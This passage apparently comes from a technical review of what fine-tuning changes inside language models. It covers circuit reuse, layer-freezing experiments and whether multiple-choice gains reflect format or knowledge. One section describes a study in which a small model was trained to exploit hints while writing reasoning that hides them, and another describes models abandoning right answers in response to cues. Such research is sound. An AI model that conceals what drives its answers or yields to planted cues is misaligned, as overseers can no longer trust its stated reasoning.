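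Let p_ft(y | x) be the probability of token y after prompt x in the fine-tuning data. With z_y as the logit of token y, the log-probability that the model gives to y is z_y minus the logarithm of the sum of all e^z. The loss on the prompt is therefore

loss = −Σ_y p_ft(y | x) z_y + log Σ_y e^(z_y)

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_y is −p_ft(y | x), and that of the second term is the softmax, p(y | x). So the derivative of the loss is p(y | x) − p_ft(y | x). Since the logits are Wφ(x), the gradient for W is the column vector of these differences times the row vector φ(x)ᵀ.

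Gradient descent moves W in the opposite direction. Before the first step, the model still gives roughly the probabilities it learned in pretraining, p_pre. With learning rate η, and π(x) for how often each prompt occurs, the first step is

ΔW = η Σ_x π(x) [p_ft(· | x) − p_pre(· | x)] φ(x)ᵀ

In the grammar, one hidden symbol determines what can come next, so prompts with the same hidden symbol have the same features. Luo and colleagues assume that the features of different hidden symbols are at right angles to each other, so when we multiply ΔW by the features of one symbol, the terms for all other symbols are zero. The change in the logits is therefore proportional to p_ft − p_pre for that symbol.

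For the quiz, this first step is the same as in the toy example with four options. The changes are smaller in the grammar. If six tokens could each follow with probability 1/6 and fine-tuning keeps three of them, the probabilities of those three rise to 1/3 and the others fall to 0, a change of 1/6 each.

The argument may also explain why some rules disappear from the output sooner than others. A rule high in the tree affects the visible tokens only through the choices below it, so dropping it changes their probabilities less. With three pairs left for each symbol, the change shrinks by a factor of about √3 with each level up. If the time a rule takes to disappear is inversely proportional to this change, rules at each level should take about 1.7 times as long as those one level below. The measured times fit this pattern.

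But the derivation assumes fixed features, so it can't be evidence that they stay fixed. Luo and colleagues tested that assumption with a linearised version of the whole transformer, in which each weight change has only its first-order effect and the features can't adapt during training. The linearised version matched the real model's timing only at the lowest level of the grammar and was slower at higher levels. The real network therefore does more than adjust its last step, even during the fast phase when synonyms still look alike.

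### Why the representations fade later

The slow change has a different cause. Luo and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which scales its updates so that each step moves a weight by about the learning rate, η. If successive steps go in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels, and the weight moves only about η√t. Covering a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second.

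Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at learning rates (η) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The time until the output changed was proportional to 1/η, and the time until the representations faded was proportional to 1/η², so a tenfold cut in the learning rate delays the first tenfold and the second a hundredfold. This suggests that a steady gradient changes the output, while the representations fade because noise from the random choice of training examples accumulates in the weights.

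Two further tests support this. In one, the researchers changed the loss so that it no longer pushed down tokens that were already very unlikely. The output settled, but the representations faded on the same schedule as before. In the other, they added a pull towards the pretrained weights. A strong enough pull preserved the representations throughout training and still let the output change.

The two scaling laws may help explain why Jain and colleagues found that models best preserved old abilities at low learning rates. But those models also had to learn something new, and a steady gradient towards a new computation could overwrite an old one even without noise.

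Luo and colleagues also found a problem with using relearning speed to measure what survives fine-tuning. The longer they had fine-tuned the model, the longer it took to retrain on the full grammar, even while a probe could still read the representations almost perfectly. The model first had to undo the strong suppression of the dropped rules. At the lowest level, relearning the rules always took longer than learning them from scratch in a new model. At higher levels, relearning was much faster than learning from scratch until the representations faded. These results come from a single run, but they suggest that slow relearning doesn't prove that an ability is gone.

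Luo and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends to natural language by training a 34-million-parameter transformer on texts that switched at random between English and French from one sentence to the next. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output well before 100 steps, but the model's vectors for French sentences remained distinct from its vectors for shuffled versions of those sentences until after about 100 steps. When they retrained the model on both languages up to that point, French returned almost immediately. After 1,000 or more steps of fine-tuning, relearning French took nearly as long as learning it did for a model that had never seen it. The results were similar when they fine-tuned on French alone and when they paired English with Turkish, which has a very different syntax.

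A hundred steps in this experiment cover about 3.3 million tokens, far more than a quiz of a few hundred questions contains. Training on such a quiz might therefore end well within the fast phase, though step counts from a small model at one learning rate are a poor guide to larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on code with a single style of indentation or string formatting, and saw the separation only in limited cases.

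### From counting to multiple-choice questions

The quiz resembles the counting task with the shortcut in every string, because in both the new answer is a simple function of the old one. The quiz is more favourable to remapping in that "candle" stands for B in every subject, whereas adding one to the number of a's fails on strings without the shortcut. It is harder in that the model must learn an output word that had no earlier connection with the task, whereas the counting models already print numbers and only have to change which number they print.

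In one additional experiment, which did involve new output, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar with new random ones. At the lowest level, these rules determine which pairs of tokens stand for each symbol, so replacing them is like giving a language a new vocabulary. The model's loss soon approached that of random guessing, then fell in stages as the model relearned the grammar level by level. This took much longer than the initial adjustment, even though the higher rules had not changed. But the context also used the new vocabulary, so the model had to learn to read it as well as write it. The quiz should be much easier because it leaves the questions in ordinary English and changes only the answer word.

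Neither study involves answer labels. A counting model computes a number and prints it, but a model that answers "B" has to choose an option and then find its letter. We can't infer from the counting results whether fine-tuning would change the choice, the link from the option to its letter, or a later step that turns the letter into "candle". Those results also provide little evidence on whether old mistakes carry over, because the trained models counted a's almost perfectly before fine-tuning.

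The quiz also depends on stored facts. The number of a's is in the string, but the fact that Canberra is the capital has to come from the model's weights. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned models to answer questions about people in invented biographies. The models could recall the facts only if pretraining had stated them in several different wordings. Remapping needs an answer that the model already computes when it reads the question, so a fact that it can recite only in the original wording may not be enough.

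In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also used invented biographies to study what happens to old facts when a model learns new ones. They trained a small transformer on two groups of people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with group B's. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly returned even though the model never saw group A again, and then slowly and permanently declined. When the new answers overlapped with those of both groups, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

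Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a common shift. Facts about different people share part of their internal representation, so each training step on a new fact also moves the vectors for the old ones. When all the new answers lie in one region of the vocabulary, these movements add up and push every vector towards that region. The vectors keep their positions relative to each other, so the old facts are hidden but not lost. Subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse. The later decline comes from changes to individual facts, which no single correction can undo.

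A similar shift seems plausible in the quiz, since it has only four possible answers, though the shift could also affect responses to other prompts. Strictly speaking, it would change f(x), the state from which the model produces its answer. But if all the vectors move by the same amount, the choices among A, B, C and D stay as distinct as before, so a small change to the output step could still use them.

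The old representation may also survive without fine-tuning using it. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on seven geometric tasks with 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle that three of them form. The models never saw coordinates, but Park could read each city's location from the models' vectors. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned a model on one task at a time, mixing in some of the original data. A model fine-tuned on angles could also use the new cities in the other tasks to a considerable extent, while one fine-tuned on distances could use them only for distances.

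When Park fine-tuned on pairs of tasks that included distance, a probe trained on the old cities misplaced the invented cities by nearly ten times as much as it did after fine-tuning on other pairs. The probe's errors weren't as large on a model trained on the invented cities from the start, so the cities' unusual location wasn't the cause. Park's explanation is that gradient descent on some tasks can bypass a representation that the model uses when it answers. Fine-tuning on the quiz could bypass the base model's choice of an option in the same way.

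## What does fine-tuning change in real language models, and in which layers?

Researchers usually describe fine-tuning as making shallow edits to a model's existing representations and circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out a task). Sharkey and colleagues describe it this way in their review, and Jain and colleagues drew much the same conclusion from the wrappers they found in synthetic tasks. But keeping existing circuits can mean that a model uses the same attention heads or that it reaches the same answers. Remapping requires the same answers, and a model can easily reach different ones with the same heads.

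### Which box is the apple in?

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested whether models can keep track of objects. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, was right 66% of the time, and Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, was right 67% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B (using LoRA) and FLoat-7B (using full fine-tuning), reached 82%, although their training data had nothing to do with boxes.

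Prakash and colleagues found the circuit in Llama-7B using path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another and measures how far the right answer's probability falls. The circuit has 72 attention heads in four groups. Some heads compute the right object's position in the text, others pass that position on, and a last group attends to the position and copies the object to the output. The position works much like the pointer that Mueller and colleagues found in multiple-choice questions.

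Prakash and colleagues then replaced the output of every head outside the 72-head circuit with its average. Llama-7B still scored 66%. The same 72 heads scored 73% in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, while random sets of the same size scored 1% or less. With their new weights, the original heads did better than the whole original model, but they didn't account for all the improvement. When the researchers searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original ones. The added heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

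To locate the improvement, they introduced cross-model activation patching. This method gives the same prompt to two models and copies a component's output from one into the same component of the other, whereas ordinary activation patching uses two prompts in one model. If Goat-7B answers the apple question correctly and Llama-7B doesn't, one can copy the outputs of a few of Goat-7B's attention heads into Llama-7B and check whether it then answers correctly. This can work only if the two models still represent information in compatible ways, which training does not guarantee.

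Replacing the outputs of Llama-7B's object-fetching heads with those from the fine-tuned models raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned models' full level. That isn't very surprising, because those heads write the answer, so the patch copies the answer itself. It is more informative that patching the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially. Their outputs encode where the object is rather than which object it is, so Llama-7B's own later heads could evidently use the better signal.

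This is good evidence that fine-tuning kept the method, but not that it remapped answers. The models print the same kind of answer before and after fine-tuning. Since accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, the arithmetic models must give a different answer on at least 16% of the prompts. The improvement came partly from a step before the answer, which means that f in the formal hypothesis improved.

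### A security model that inherited its detector

Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, found a similar mix of old and new in models that judge whether a script is malicious. The scripts are in PowerShell, a language administrators use to control computers. He compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model built from the same base model through further pretraining on security texts and separate instruction training. Fetterman treats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, but a mechanism the two share most likely comes from the base model they both started from.

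The test set had 293 pairs of scripts. Each pair had one malicious and one benign script containing the same suspicious commands, so a model couldn't tell them apart just by spotting a command. Path patching traced much of Foundation-Sec's decision to one head in the first layer and a few heads in layer 12 of 32. Replacing the signal from four of the layer-12 heads cut the average lead of "malicious" over "benign" from 4.71 to 0.89 and changed the verdict on 87 of the 293 pairs.

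Llama used the same first-layer head and combined the evidence in layer 12. However, a different head in that layer had the largest effect, and the signal was spread over more heads than in Foundation-Sec. On a subset of 74 pairs, patching a compact route changed 24 of Foundation-Sec's verdicts and 11 of Llama's. When Fetterman patched a broader group of heads, 36 of Llama's verdicts changed. So security training seems to have concentrated an existing route in fewer heads.

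Fine-tuning also changed how the model used the evidence. Foundation-Sec was more accurate than Llama on ordinary scripts, but it misjudged 19 of 153 malicious scripts that Fetterman had rewritten without changing what they do, while Llama misjudged none of them. In the failures he examined most closely, the layer-12 heads still responded to the malicious content, but feed-forward computation before layer 13 transformed their output so that it favoured "benign".

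A probe that only checked whether the old evidence had survived would have missed this change. The change partly resembles remapping, since an old signal survives and the model uses it differently. But it affects the verdict rather than the word that expresses it, and it happens less than halfway through the network. The failures come from a few kinds of rewriting with four to six scripts each, so they are better evidence that such reversals occur than of how common they are.

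### Two hundred examples and an old habit

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) is the closest study to the quiz because it follows multiple-choice answers through several stages of training. Gupta and colleagues looked at how often models abandon a right answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue undid 69–92% of these switches across four kinds of cue. Resetting eight random heads undid at most 8%. In Llama and OLMo, the strongest heads are the ones Sun and colleagues identified as decision heads.

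Most of the base models already followed cues in plain text. In chat format, they rarely answered correctly even without a cue, so there were few right answers for a cue to change. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the model then followed cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads found in Llama's own instruction-tuned version undid 54–73% of its switches away from right answers, compared with at most 3% for random heads.

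None of those 200 examples taught the model to follow a hint, so training must have made an existing mechanism work in a new format. Even 200 programming examples had about the same effect on behaviour. Without any training, adding eight turns of ordinary dialogue to the prompt raised how often the base model gave the cued answer from 22% to 69%, on questions where an instruction-tuned model switches. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models trained on 200 examples answered only 48–54% of uncued questions correctly, against 73% for the fully trained version.

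This is probably the best evidence that a few examples can be enough for fine-tuning because the model can already do the necessary computation. But the change is on the input side, since training affects whether a chat prompt triggers that computation. Fine-tuning on a quiz could change both how the model processes the prompt and how it maps its answers to outputs, if the base model doesn't treat the prompt as a question it should answer.

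A later training stage changed the choice itself. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints of the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models before and after their final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's outputs instead of showing it the desired ones. The effect of cues grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. To locate the change, they ran each 7- or 8-billion-parameter checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, keeping everything else the same. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved its effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, and answers to questions without a cue stayed correct.

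The six layers were 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo, just below the heads that attend to the cued letter. Reinforcement learning had thus changed which option the model picked, not just how it printed its choice, largely by changing where the middle layers attended. The first controls were less clear, because some random sets of layers in Tulu moved the effect just as far. Those sets included layer 17, which contains an important head further along the route. In new controls that avoided the known route, none of 20 random sets per model moved the effect by as much as 30% of the difference.

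### Why the last layers seem to change most

In comparisons, base and fine-tuned models often differ most near the output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares OLMo 2 and Mistral models before and after instruction training. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same texts relative to each other, where 1 means the arrangements are identical. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 by the last layer. In a separate training run on the 13-billion-parameter model, the weights of the last layer changed about twice as much as those of the early layers.

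In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found much the same in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They fully fine-tuned each model on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation. CKA dropped most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Answers decoded with the logit lens also improved after fine-tuning, mostly in the later layers.

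These results don't establish that fine-tuning mainly changes how the model expresses its answers. Late vectors would probably differ most even if training had edited every layer equally, because the residual stream is a running sum. If fine-tuning makes each of 20 layers add the same small shift in the same direction, the vector will have moved 20 times as far after layer 20 as after layer 1. An edit confined to layer 5 can also affect every layer above it. And since the lens is unreliable in early layers, it could easily miss a change there.

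Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the layers that change most are also the ones the task depends on. They used edge attribution patching, which scores edges, the connections along which one component's output feeds into another's input. The direct way to measure an edge's importance is to replace the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt and see how much worse the output gets. Doing this separately for every edge takes too much compute in a large model (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, 2025).

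Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together. For sentiment classification, let L be the logit of the right label minus that of the best wrong label. Let x be a normal prompt, and x′ the same prompt with its most telling words masked. Write a(x) and a(x′) for the activations the edge delivers in each case. The gradient ∇L says how much L changes for a small change in each number the receiving component reads. The score is then

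score = | average over prompts of ∇L · (a(x) − a(x′)) |

Suppose the gradient is (0.5, 0). If masking the words changes one edge's signal by (2, 0), the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so cutting that edge should lower the right label's lead by about 1. If masking changes another edge's signal by (0, 10), the score is 0, because the change is five times as large but in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

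The formula assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which is accurate only for small changes. So Li and colleagues checked the 400 highest-scoring edges by patching them. Performance fell by 79–86%, depending on the model and task. Patching 400 random edges lowered it by 44–67%, so the scores pick out the more important edges, but the rest of the network also affects performance.

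The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers with the largest attention changes often did not have the highest importance scores, and overall the size of a change was only weakly related to its layer's importance for the task. A large change in the last layers is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning's effect on the task comes mainly from those layers.

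This mismatch doesn't refute remapping either. The scores measure how much the fine-tuned model relies on a connection, not how much it relies on what training changed there. If fine-tuning had only remapped the answers, the layers that compute them would be important but nearly unchanged, which would produce the same mismatch. To find out which changes matter, researchers have to undo some of them or prevent them during training.

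*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* also reports exchanging blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, exchanging the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, while exchanging middle layers raised it by 0.3. Differences this small are very weak evidence about where fine-tuning has its effect.

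### What training only the last layers can do

Freezing layers tests remapping more directly than comparing finished models does. If researchers train only the last two layers, the earlier layers still compute the same vectors for any given prompt. Any new behaviour on that prompt must then come from g′, the changed step from answer to output.

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) applies this kind of test to the language in which a model answers. Multilingual models often solve a problem posed in Hindi or Arabic but reply in English. Using the logit lens on Qwen-3-32B, Tamo and colleagues found that English words dominate the readings until about layer 55 of 64, whatever the language of the question. Words in the question's language become more common only after that.

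The training questions covered five business subjects in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and each came with written reasoning in the same language. Training used 80% of the 2,500 examples. In one version of the model, every layer was trained, and in another, only the last two were. The table shows the results on questions outside the business subjects. Accuracy counts right answers in any language (for XQuAD it is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words).

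| Test of Qwen-3-32B | Measure | Before | All layers trained | Last two layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, instructions in English | Right language | 8.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| | Accuracy | 60.5% | 78.8% | 74.4% |
| School mathematics (MGSM), all in one language | Right language | 65.6% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| | Accuracy | 66.6% | 90.5% | 86.8% |
| Reading comprehension (XQuAD), all in one language | Right language | 81.1% | 100% | 99.8% |
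| | Accuracy | 55.5% | 57.6% | 55.9% |

So changing only the last two layers was enough to control the language, and the effect carried over to subjects that weren't in the training data. Accuracy also rose, which changing only the language should not cause. Training on business questions probably didn't teach the model much mathematics, so some of its earlier errors may have come from not finishing an answer or not giving it in a usable form.

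Another possible explanation is that the trained layers change what the frozen layers compute by changing the text they read. When a model writes out its reasoning, each word becomes input for the next step. Freezing layers guarantees the same f for the same prompt, but not over a long answer. Testing the model on questions with one-word answers would prevent this effect.

Tamo and colleagues got about 4 points higher accuracy on both MMLU and mathematics by training all the layers than by training only the last two. Either training the earlier layers helped or training more parameters did. Even when they trained only the last two layers, they trained about 1.5 billion parameters, far more than the edit in the toy example needs.

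Training only the last layer of Bloom-7.1B, an older multilingual model, raised the share of answers in the right language from 29% to 99% on MMLU with English instructions, while accuracy fell slightly, from 22.3% to 21.1%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model had little ability to preserve before training. Training the full model raised accuracy to 33.7%.

Two of the checks in *LinguaMap* are weaker than they look. When Tamo and colleagues trained randomly chosen layers instead of the last ones, Qwen's accuracy on MMLU fell to 1.7%. A score so far below chance suggests that this training broke the model, not that only the last layers can learn to control language. They also cite the unchanged similarity between languages in the middle layers as evidence that the change had not spread backwards, but those layers were frozen, so their vectors for the same prompts could not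 have changed.

Harder tasks give a different result. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports experiments that divided OLMo 2 models into five blocks of layers and varied which blocks received LoRA corrections, while keeping the total number of trained parameters roughly the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% when only the last block was trainable and 19% when all five were. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% when only one block, neither the first nor the last, was trainable and 28% when all five were.

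The pattern was the same on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, when the 13-billion-parameter model was divided more finely, into ten blocks. Training the fifth block gave an accuracy of 47.7%, and training the last gave 38.2%. So the layers whose vectors change most during ordinary fine-tuning can be a bad place to train.

One reason for the contrast with *LinguaMap* may be that a model can choose a language after it has worked out what to say, whereas a mathematics problem may require it to work out the answer better. If so, fine-tuning for mathematics has to change f. But LoRA corrections in the last block also have much less capacity than two fully trainable layers, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Neither study trained a model to give a known answer under a new code word.

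### When there is no finished answer to reuse

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies, including the one by Prakash and colleagues, chose tasks that the base model could already do. They instead fine-tuned models on five kinds of arithmetic that the base models did badly. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 92% on continuing a number sequence.

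The study used a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and normal activations, which makes its linear estimate of each edge's effect more reliable. At each of several checkpoints, it treated the 5% of edges with the highest scores as the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, edges (the connections between components) entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate at which components did. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little.

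Part of that gap may come from how edges and components are counted. An edge drops out as soon as its score falls below the threshold, whereas a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. But the layers with the most edge changes seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues gave higher-rank LoRA corrections to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy was 92.2% on number sequences and 82.7% on addition and subtraction, compared with 81.7% and 77.5% when they used five random layers. On the other three tasks, the difference was about 2 points or less.

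The results of Wang and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues are compatible, although Wang and colleagues see a contradiction. A model can keep most of its components but connect them differently, and it probably has to when the old connections give wrong answers. On two-step sums such as (61 − 45) × 45, the base model was right 0.9% of the time, and standard LoRA raised this to 60–65%. A simple change of output seems unlikely to have produced that gain unless the base model was already computing the correct results but not outputting them.

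In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar report a case in which reinforcement learning may have added new computation. They trained Google's small Gemma 3 1B model to exploit hints in multiple-choice prompts while writing plausible reasoning that never mentions the hints. The trained model was right 98% of the time with a hint and 38% without one.

To look for new computation, the researchers used transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These transcoders were trained on the original model, so where they failed to reproduce the fine-tuned model's activations, the fine-tuned model may be doing something the original did not. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, near the end of the network.

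However, only about a tenth of the total change was specific to hints. As Singhal and Kumar acknowledge, the transcoders can't distinguish hint-reading from harmless changes of format. A failed reconstruction also shows only that the activations are unlike those the transcoders were trained on, and a new wording might be enough to cause that.

They found two features that were active on every tested prompt after training and on none before, and suggest that these belong to the hiding mechanism. But both features came from transcoders trained on the original model, which suggests that the original model used them on other texts. The original model may also have been able to read the hint, since Gupta and colleagues found heads that follow such cues in models before any fine-tuning. The 98% score is stronger evidence against remapping than the transcoder features, because the model now reports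 the hint instead of its own answer.

The table compares these studies. "New" includes old components that do something different after training.

| Study | Task | Training | What the model reused | What was new | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Saying which object is in a box | Conversations, or arithmetic with LoRA or full fine-tuning | The same 72 heads and the same method | More heads and better information about position | Strong for reuse in one model family; accuracy gains count against pure remapping |
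| Fetterman | Classifying scripts as malicious or benign | Further pretraining on security texts, then instruction training | An early head and a route through layer 12 | A more concentrated route and a different reading of its evidence | Moderate for reuse; few scripts behind the reversals |
| Gupta and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions with misleading cues | LoRA on about 200 assistant examples | Heads that follow cues | Use of those heads in chat format | Strong for reuse, but the change is in how the model handles the prompt |
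| Gupta and colleagues | The same | Final stage of reinforcement learning | Largely the same route | Different attention in six middle layers | Fairly strong against a change in output only |
| Li and colleagues | Sentiment, question answering, translation | Full fine-tuning | Not tested directly | Large changes in late layers, weakly related to importance | Good reason not to infer location from the size of a change |
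| *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Mathematics, recognising toxic text | LoRA in selected blocks | All layers outside the trained block | Best results from changes in the middle layers | Moderate against changes in the last layers being enough |
| Tamo and colleagues | Answering in the right language | Last one or two layers only | All earlier layers, frozen | Control of the output language | Strong that late changes can be enough for language |
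| Wang and colleagues | Arithmetic the base model did badly | Mainly LoRA | Most components | Many connections, mainly in the middle layers | Moderate for rewiring; the count depends on a threshold |
| Singhal and Kumar | Exploiting hints without admitting it | Reinforcement learning | Possibly existing features and cue-following heads | Unfamiliar activations in layers 20–23 | Weak for new computation |

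## How much of the gain from multiple-choice fine-tuning is format and how much is knowledge?

When a model gets more multiple-choice questions right after fine-tuning, it may have learned new answers, or it may have learned to print the label of an answer it already favoured. Either can raise accuracy by the same amount. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that training on questions and answers can combine the two effects, which makes the gains hard to interpret. If fine-tuning only remaps answers, all of the gain should come from learning the format.

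### Scoring the text as well as the letter

One way to separate format from knowledge is to score the model twice. Label scoring lists the options and checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. Text scoring leaves out the letters and checks which option's words the model is most likely to produce after the question.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions with four options each. Before fine-tuning, it picks the right answer text on 60 questions but the right letter on only 28. After fine-tuning, it picks the right letter on 70.

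| Invented data | Text right before (60 questions) | Text wrong before (40 questions) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right letter before fine-tuning | 17 | 11 | 28 |
| Right letter after fine-tuning | 57 | 13 | 70 |
| Gain | 40 | 2 | 42 |

Learning to print the right letter could explain 40 of the 42 points, because the model already preferred the right text on those questions.

Suppose a second model also goes from 28 to 70 right letters, but picked the right text on only 35 questions before fine-tuning. Those earlier choices can account for at most 35 of its 70 right letters, and guessing on the other 65 questions would add about 16. The model must have found the remaining 19 or so in some other way. If its text score also rose after fine-tuning, it probably learned some answers.

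Text scores can be too low, though, and then the table counts some old knowledge as new. A model may spread its probability over several ways of saying the same thing, so that a common wrong option beats a rare right one. It also can't compare the options, because it doesn't see them together.

### Models that can't print the letter

This gap is large in small models. In *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 32,000 multiple-choice examples. Half came from SciQ (science questions with supporting passages) and half from SWAG (choosing a plausible continuation). They also trained versions on SciQ or SWAG alone, and tested on other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. CopyColors is a version of the Colors task, which requires almost no knowledge.

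| Test | Guessing | Letter, before | Text, before | Letter, after both | Letter, after SciQ only | Letter, after SWAG only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25.0 | 24.7 | 46.1 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 35.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 25.0 | 24.6 | 39.8 | 51.0 | 33.5 | 52.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50.0 | 51.6 | 73.4 | 62.4 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| CopyColors, 4 options | 25.0 | 31.0 | 97.0 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 |
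| CopyColors, 10 options | 10.0 | 9.0 | 97.0 | 85.0 | 99.0 | 15.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the letter answers were no better than guesses on the first three tests, although the text scores were well above chance. Putting three solved examples in the prompt didn't help on ARC-Easy, where accuracy stayed at 24.4%.

Much of the gain on ARC-Easy evidently comes from format. Bunn and colleagues also gave ten checkpoints from OLMo's pretraining the same fine-tuning, and accuracy on ARC-Easy afterward rose steadily from earlier checkpoints to later ones, so the differences must come from what the model had learned in pretraining.

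But format can't explain everything in the table. After training on SciQ alone, the model labelled colours perfectly and still scored only 33.5% on HellaSwag, compared with 52.8% after training on SWAG alone. Both training sets use the letters A to D, so SWAG must have taught something more specific, perhaps how to recognise a plausible continuation or regularities in how people build such questions.

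On PIQA, the fine-tuned model's letter answers were 11 percentage points less accurate than the base model's text choices. The model hadn't fully learned to express as letters the answers it could already choose as text. The number of options is not an obvious explanation, because although PIQA has two options and the training questions had four, the model was also perfect on CopyColors with two options.

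With the number of training steps fixed, accuracy kept rising as the SWAG training set grew from 10 examples to 50,000. A model that only had to learn to answer with one of four letters should need far fewer examples, unless labelling is itself hard for a model this small. A much smaller change may be enough to teach larger models the format. The company Aleph Alpha describes a method that teaches a model a benchmark's format by freezing its weights and training only ten new vectors for about 80 steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, those vectors contain about 42,000 numbers. The frozen weights keep whatever facts they stored, although the new vectors may affect which facts the model uses.

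### The gap between old and new models

Format also distorts comparisons between models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They asked whether models trained after November 2023 do better than older ones with the same pretraining compute C (the number of arithmetic operations), and fitted this equation:

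accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, c is the point at which more compute starts to help, and α is how much it helps. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage.

On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, newer models had an advantage over older ones (θ) of 7.3 percentage points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model for three epochs on the same set of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and the advantage fell to 0.5 points. Older models gained much more from this training than newer ones, and some rose from chance level by more than ten points.

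The older models probably didn't catch up by learning facts from the 100,000 questions, because even without fine-tuning, they trailed the newer models by only 0.8 points on MMLU when the researchers scored the text of the options. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions that researchers usually score by text, the newer models were ahead by 0.1 points when scored by text and 12 points when scored by letter. So the newer models were mostly better at answering in letters, probably because their pretraining had included more material resembling the tests.

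The same training also made ability visible in much smaller models. The older models normally start to score above chance on MMLU at around the scale of Pythia 6.9B, but after 64,000 training examples they did so at around the scale of Pythia 410M.

However, these results measure the gap between models, not everything a model gains from fine-tuning. All the models could have learned the same new skill as well as the format. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, newer models led by 19.1 points, and this gap also shrank, to 0.5 points, after equal training. GSM8K has no option letters, so the training must have supplied something else there, such as practice in writing out solutions.

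### Answers a model recognises but doesn't produce

Even the text score can miss knowledge that a model has. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one:

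K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

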